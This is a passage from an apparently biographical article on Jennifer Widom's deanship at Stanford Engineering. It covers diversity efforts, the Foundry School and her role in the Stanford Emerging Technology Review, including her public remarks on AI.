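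Diversity was also a theme of SOE-Future, and there is some evidence of progress. In an October 2018 letter published by Stanford Engineering, Widom wrote that the incoming class of graduate students was the most diverse in the school's history. In another letter, she wrote that the biggest gains had come in the three largest departments, mechanical engineering, electrical engineering and computer science, and that at least four women would be joining the faculty. Drell told The Stanford Daily that the school's recruitment of women faculty "has been ramping up". All of this comes from the people responsible for the policy, and "most diverse" only compares the class with earlier ones at the same school. Widom also wrote that the school still had much to do, especially in recruiting graduate students and faculty from underrepresented minorities.

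She later announced further measures in *Stanford Engineering is expanding its equity and inclusion efforts*, in response to anger and distress in the school over anti-Black racism. Widom then reported in *An update on School of Engineering diversity initiatives* that a large donation had allowed the school to expand two outreach programmes, SURF and SERGE.

The clearest example of working with the rest of the university is the Catalyst for Collaborative Solutions, which began under Drell. When she was appointed, Widom promised to see it through, and it is the subject of a March 2018 letter listed in Stanford Engineering's *Letters from Dean Jennifer Widom*.

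Widom said in a podcast during her deanship that nearly 20% of Stanford's students were majoring in computer science and that the university was struggling to keep up with demand. She guessed that many of these students wanted to apply computing to some other interest, in which case universities would have to change what they taught. Her comments do not show how far Stanford had changed its own curriculum.

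In 2018 she received the Erna Hamburger Prize from the EPFL-WISH Foundation, which promotes women in science at EPFL, the Swiss federal university in Lausanne. Stanford Engineering celebrated its centenary on 15 May 2025 with about 3,000 guests and more than 50 research exhibits, and Widom spoke at the event, according to the school's *A once-in-a-century birthday celebration*. By then she had been co-chairing the Review for two years. The school's *Dean* page still named her as dean in late November 2026.

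### The Foundry School

In 2026 Widom played a small but important part in bringing Stanford into the Foundry School, a programme to train engineers, technicians and entrepreneurs for advanced manufacturing. The programme is part of Pax Silica, the US State Department's main effort on AI and supply chain security. Georgia Tech (2026), one of the partner universities, cites the department's estimate that American manufacturers will need to fill 3.8 million jobs by 2033.

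Alderson (2026), in *‘Academic, not partisan’*, describes how Stanford joined. In the spring, its president, Jonathan Levin, learned of a chance to help develop the curriculum and asked Widom whether anyone at Stanford would be interested. She suggested Professors Allison Okamura and Joseph DeSimone, a chemical engineer who had co-founded a 3D-printing company. Levin spoke to them, and they agreed to take it on. DeSimone gave this account, and the school's communications office confirmed it.

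The State Department and Stanford became formal partners on 24 June. Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio launched the school on 3 September, with Stanford leading and Georgia Tech and six other universities taking part. Stanford planned to host a core programme of ten sessions from January 2027.

Stanford's close work with the Trump administration raised the question of whether the university was taking a political side. DeSimone said the administration clearly had a role in the school's origin, but that Stanford's participation was "academic, not partisan" and the need to rebuild manufacturing was larger than any one party. A spokeswoman for Widom's school said Stanford Engineering had worked with every federal administration since the 1930s.

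## The Stanford Emerging Technology Review and Widom's public views on AI, 2023 to 2026

Well before the Foundry School, Widom had taken on another project linking Stanford with Washington, the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, which explains ten fields of research to policymakers. The School of Engineering produces it with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and the Hoover Institution, the public policy research centre at Stanford directed by former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

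### How Widom became involved

Widom described how the Review began at its launch on 14 November 2023, in a conversation with Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Hoover. According to the transcript in Hoover Institution's *The Stanford Emerging Tech Review* (2023), Senator Mark Warner of Virginia had visited Stanford and asked what the university was thinking and doing about emerging technology. Stanford arranged a day of briefings for him, which Zegart remembered as amazing but "nowhere near enough". Zegart asked Widom whether engineering faculty were interested in policy, and Widom said "absolutely". Widom then held lunches for professors who she knew cared about the effects of their work. She thought there had been two, with about a dozen professors at each. She said that people who usually concentrated on their lab work talked openly about what their research might mean for everyone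 else.

Warner's visit probably took place in 2022. The *Foreword* to the first edition of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, published in 2023, dates the conversations behind the project to "last year". In January 2024 Zegart told a Washington audience that Warner had come "two years ago", according to the Hoover Institution's transcript. The foreword adds that the briefings exposed a problem at the university, where many leading scientists and engineers did not know one another.

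Axios' *Stanford aims to help policy makers prepare for AI, robotics and more* instead gives the leading role to Rice, who it reports gathered professors at a series of lunches and then at a dinner at her house. The two accounts may describe different stages of the same effort.

### Who does what

Stanford Engineering's *Stanford School of Engineering and the Hoover Institution unveil Stanford Emerging Technology* names Rice, Widom, Zegart and John Taylor, an economist at Hoover, as the four founding co-chairs. Herbert Lin, a physicist and cyber policy specialist at Hoover, directs and edits the Review. For the first edition, ten senior professors each led the work on one field and gave a seminar on it. Eighteen postdoctoral researchers and eleven undergraduates conducted 75 interviews with faculty from 30 departments and drafted background material. By 2026 the project involved more than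 100 scholars.

Chapters start with the basic concepts of a field, then cover recent advances, likely developments and the issues policymakers will face. The Review deliberately makes no specific policy recommendations. According to its forewords, Washington already has plenty of reports full of forgotten or outdated recommendations.

At the launch Widom described herself as "on the technology side of this project". She had recruited engineering faculty, who brought in their students and postdoctoral researchers. She left most of the questions about reaching policymakers to Zegart. "I don't really know that well how Washington works," she said. She had learned on a call with the Review's advisory board that a member of Congress would not take home an excellent paper, read it all that night and come back with questions. Axios reported that John Hennessy, a former Stanford president who advises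 the project, warned that an annual report would not keep policymakers up to date. The Review has since added briefings, short videos and multi-day courses for congressional staff.

### The three editions

Each edition covers ten fields. Nine appear in all three editions, some under slightly different names: AI, biotechnology, cryptography, energy, materials science, neuroscience, robotics, semiconductors and space. (The 2026 foreword gives the number as eight.) The tenth field is different in each edition.

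| Edition | Tenth field | Senators at the Washington launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nuclear technologies | Todd Young, Mark Warner |
| 2025 | Lasers | Todd Young, John Hickenlooper |
| 2026 | Quantum technologies | Chris Coons, Dave McCormick |

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review had no 2024 edition because its organisers waited for a new administration to take office, according to its website. Each pair of senators had one Democrat and one Republican. At the 2025 launch, Rice stressed that scientists led the project and said the speakers were not political scientists "talking about technologies that we don't understand", according to the Hoover Institution's transcript.

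At the launch in January 2024, Warner thanked Stanford for its list of technologies but asked whether such a list was "focusing" or "limiting". He worried that a breakthrough could come tomorrow and leave a slow-moving government stuck with outdated priorities. The first foreword had called the ten fields "a starting point, not an end point", and Widom had said at the Stanford launch that she was excited to see what the next ten would be. So far the list has changed much less than these remarks suggested. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) defends the limit of ten, saying it imposes discipline on what the report covers and how deeply.

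The 2026 edition names three co-chairs, Rice, Widom and Zegart, who all signed its foreword. Taylor had also signed the foreword to the first edition. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's list of people still included him as a co-chair in June 2026, but the 2026 report and Hoover's announcement of it both leave him out.

### What Widom has said about AI

Most of what Widom said about AI at the 2023 launch was about what universities can do that companies can't. The most important feature of academic research, she said, is that "it's not market driven, it's curiosity driven". Professors choose problems they find interesting, challenging or important, and do not need to make a profit. She also called them "generally impartial" and said they were giving the Review impartial explanations of where each technology stood and where it was going.

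Widom said AI posed a particular difficulty because it needs "massive amounts of computation that companies have that we don't have". Stanford was discussing how to innovate in different directions from companies, she said. Her faculty wanted to use AI for sustainability, human health and curing disease, which she thought companies might not pursue in the same way.

Figures in the 2026 edition illustrate the gap in AI resources between universities and technology companies. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on about 25,000 specialised chips running for about 100 days. On 300 chips of the same type, the job would take nearly 23 years. Princeton said in 2024 that it would buy 300 chips of a newer type for about $9 million, while Meta planned to buy 350,000 by the end of that year for about $10 billion. The US government has been piloting a shared pool of computing power, data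 and tools for academic researchers since January 2024. The AI chapter gives the pool's authorised funding as $2.6 billion over six years, or roughly $430 million a year. Technology companies invested more than $27 billion in AI in 2023.

Zegart also asked Widom what excited and worried her most. Widom said she was excited about AI, but perhaps more so about the breadth of engineering. As dean, she had learned how much new materials matter for energy and how biologists' discoveries can improve health. Her biggest concern was "misuse of the technology" for purposes that everyone in the room would agree were not productive for society, though she gave no example. Zegart replied that she worried more about a divided society that does not believe in truth.

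Widom and Rice also introduced the Review together in a video. The Review's summary of the video emphasises responsible use and the dangers of autocracies gaining an undue advantage, but does not distinguish Widom's words from Rice's.

On 12 December 2025 Widom and Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, interviewed Google's co-founder Sergey Brin at an event for the engineering school's centenary. The school's entrepreneurship centre, STVP (2025), reports that Brin discussed the state of AI, among other subjects. Widom said in the Hoover Institution's announcement of the review's 2026 edition the following month that technology was advancing "at a faster pace than ever" and that policymakers and business leaders needed to stay informed.

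Her most specific recent remarks come from the Washington launch, held in the US Capitol on 28 January 2026. According to the Hoover Institution's account, Widom said that AI was "absolutely going to change education", from primary school through university. Widom, who had already rebuilt her own database course for online and then for in-person teaching, said teachers would have to rethink their courses fundamentally. She called this "super exciting", but acknowledged that it would require a great deal of work from teachers and from school and university administrators.

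Widom said that when she first discussed the Review with officials in Washington two years earlier, about a third of the questions were about AI. "Now it seems to be 95% AI," she said. She encouraged the audience to read about biotechnology too, because developments in that field raise important questions about what research people should and should not do. The Review's first edition had warned that biotechnology could eventually transform society as much as computing.

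Widom does not appear to have spoken publicly about AI causing a catastrophe or about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. However, the 2026 foreword she signed with Rice and Zegart describes scientific cooperation with China as essential for reducing shared risks, including "AI-enabled nuclear command and control disasters".

### What the 2026 edition says about AI

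The AI chapter in the 2026 edition of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review warns that even the most advanced models fail in ways that are unpredictable and hard to fix. Changes to a picture of a stop sign that are invisible to the naked eye can make a model classify it as a yield sign. In one study, programmers with AI assistants wrote less secure code but believed it was more secure. When a Stanford professor asked a model for ten of her publications in September 2024, it made up five. The chapter says researchers are working on fixes, but these often work only in specific cases. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can also stop pursuing their original objective, a problem called "goal drift". On governance, the chapter mostly describes what governments have done. The Trump administration revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI safety, and several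 states have passed their own laws, which supporters see as useful experiments and critics as a patchwork that hampers business. The European Union has banned some uses of AI and set requirements for high-risk systems. International summits focused on safety in 2023 but had shifted towards innovation and adoption by 2025. The chapter also suggests that open models and cheaper training methods may weaken export controls. The Review's online summary of the 2025 edition was firmer, saying that agreement between rival nations on regulating basic AI research "may well be impossible", while rules for particular applications may be easier to make.

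The chapter gives September 2025 as its time of writing. AI agents have improved greatly since then, so its account of their limitations is already out of date, much as Hennessy had warned.

### How impartial is the Review?

Widom's main argument for impartiality is that professors do not need their research to make a profit. The Review's funding sources therefore matter, but neither the 2023 nor the 2026 foreword lists them. The Hoover Institution says the Review is housed under its Technology Policy Accelerator, a research programme on technology and national interests.

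The contributors' links with industry are easier to establish. Fei-Fei Li, the faculty adviser for the AI chapter, co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and is chief executive of World Labs, an AI start-up, according to Fortune (2025). Rice sits on the board of C3.ai, an AI software company, according to her biography on the Review's website. Thomas Siebel, whom the website lists as C3.ai's chairman and chief executive, sits on the Review's advisory board, as do former Google head Eric Schmidt, technology investor Mary Meeker and JPMorgan Chase vice chairman Peter Scher. One of the launch events in January 2024 took place at the bank's Washington office, according to the Hoover Institution's invitation. The advisory board also includes academics and former public officials.

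Stanford has its own interests in the technology industry. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford's big AI bet* (2026) reports that an early licence to Google earned the university $336 million, and argues that AI research on campus still depends on resources from an industry that venture capital sustains. Curiosity may well drive a professor's research at Stanford, but the research often leads to a company. The Review's forewords list Alphabet, Nvidia and other companies that Stanford faculty, researchers and former students founded, and present this closeness to business as an advantage.

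None of this shows that anyone slanted the AI chapter, and parts of it are unfavourable to AI companies. It says that some employers are replacing people with AI because it costs less, even though it may do the job less well. It covers the copyright lawsuits against AI developers, including one that Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. The 2026 foreword warns that industry's dominance is likely to skew AI research towards commercial interests and will make it harder for outsiders to study the weaknesses and risks of AI models.

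The Review is less neutral about the United States and its universities. Axios calls Hoover "the mainstream-conservative think tank leading the effort" and reports its clear view that the United States and its allies should lead in technology. In December 2023 Rice told reporters that regulation had a role, but warned against regulating too soon or accepting limits that adversaries would not. The forewords Widom signed also argue for American leadership, on the grounds that democracies give researchers the freedom they need.

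The co-chairs also argue for public research funding. Federal spending on research and development fell from 1.86% of national output in 1964 to 0.66% in 2016, and in the 2026 foreword they say that private investment cannot replace it. They clearly favour more federal funding, though they don't recommend a particular budget or law. Stanford would probably benefit from an increase, but their argument may still be right. Basic research can take decades to produce useful results, and companies have good reason to favour work with quicker returns.

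The Review describes itself more modestly than Widom did at the launch. It offers "a view from Stanford, not the view from Stanford", and says that its contributors may disagree with parts of it. Some advocate particular policies under their own names. At the 2026 launch, Steven Koonin, a Hoover fellow, argued that nuclear power should play a big role in future energy systems. The co-chairs have also differed. The first foreword, which Taylor signed, warned that talent was moving from universities to companies and eroding the foundation for future research. A few weeks later, he told The Stanford Daily, in *Hoover Institution and School of Engineering launch emerging technology review* (2023), that he did not immediately see a growing disconnect between universities, industry and government, and that "there's more connectivity than people realize".
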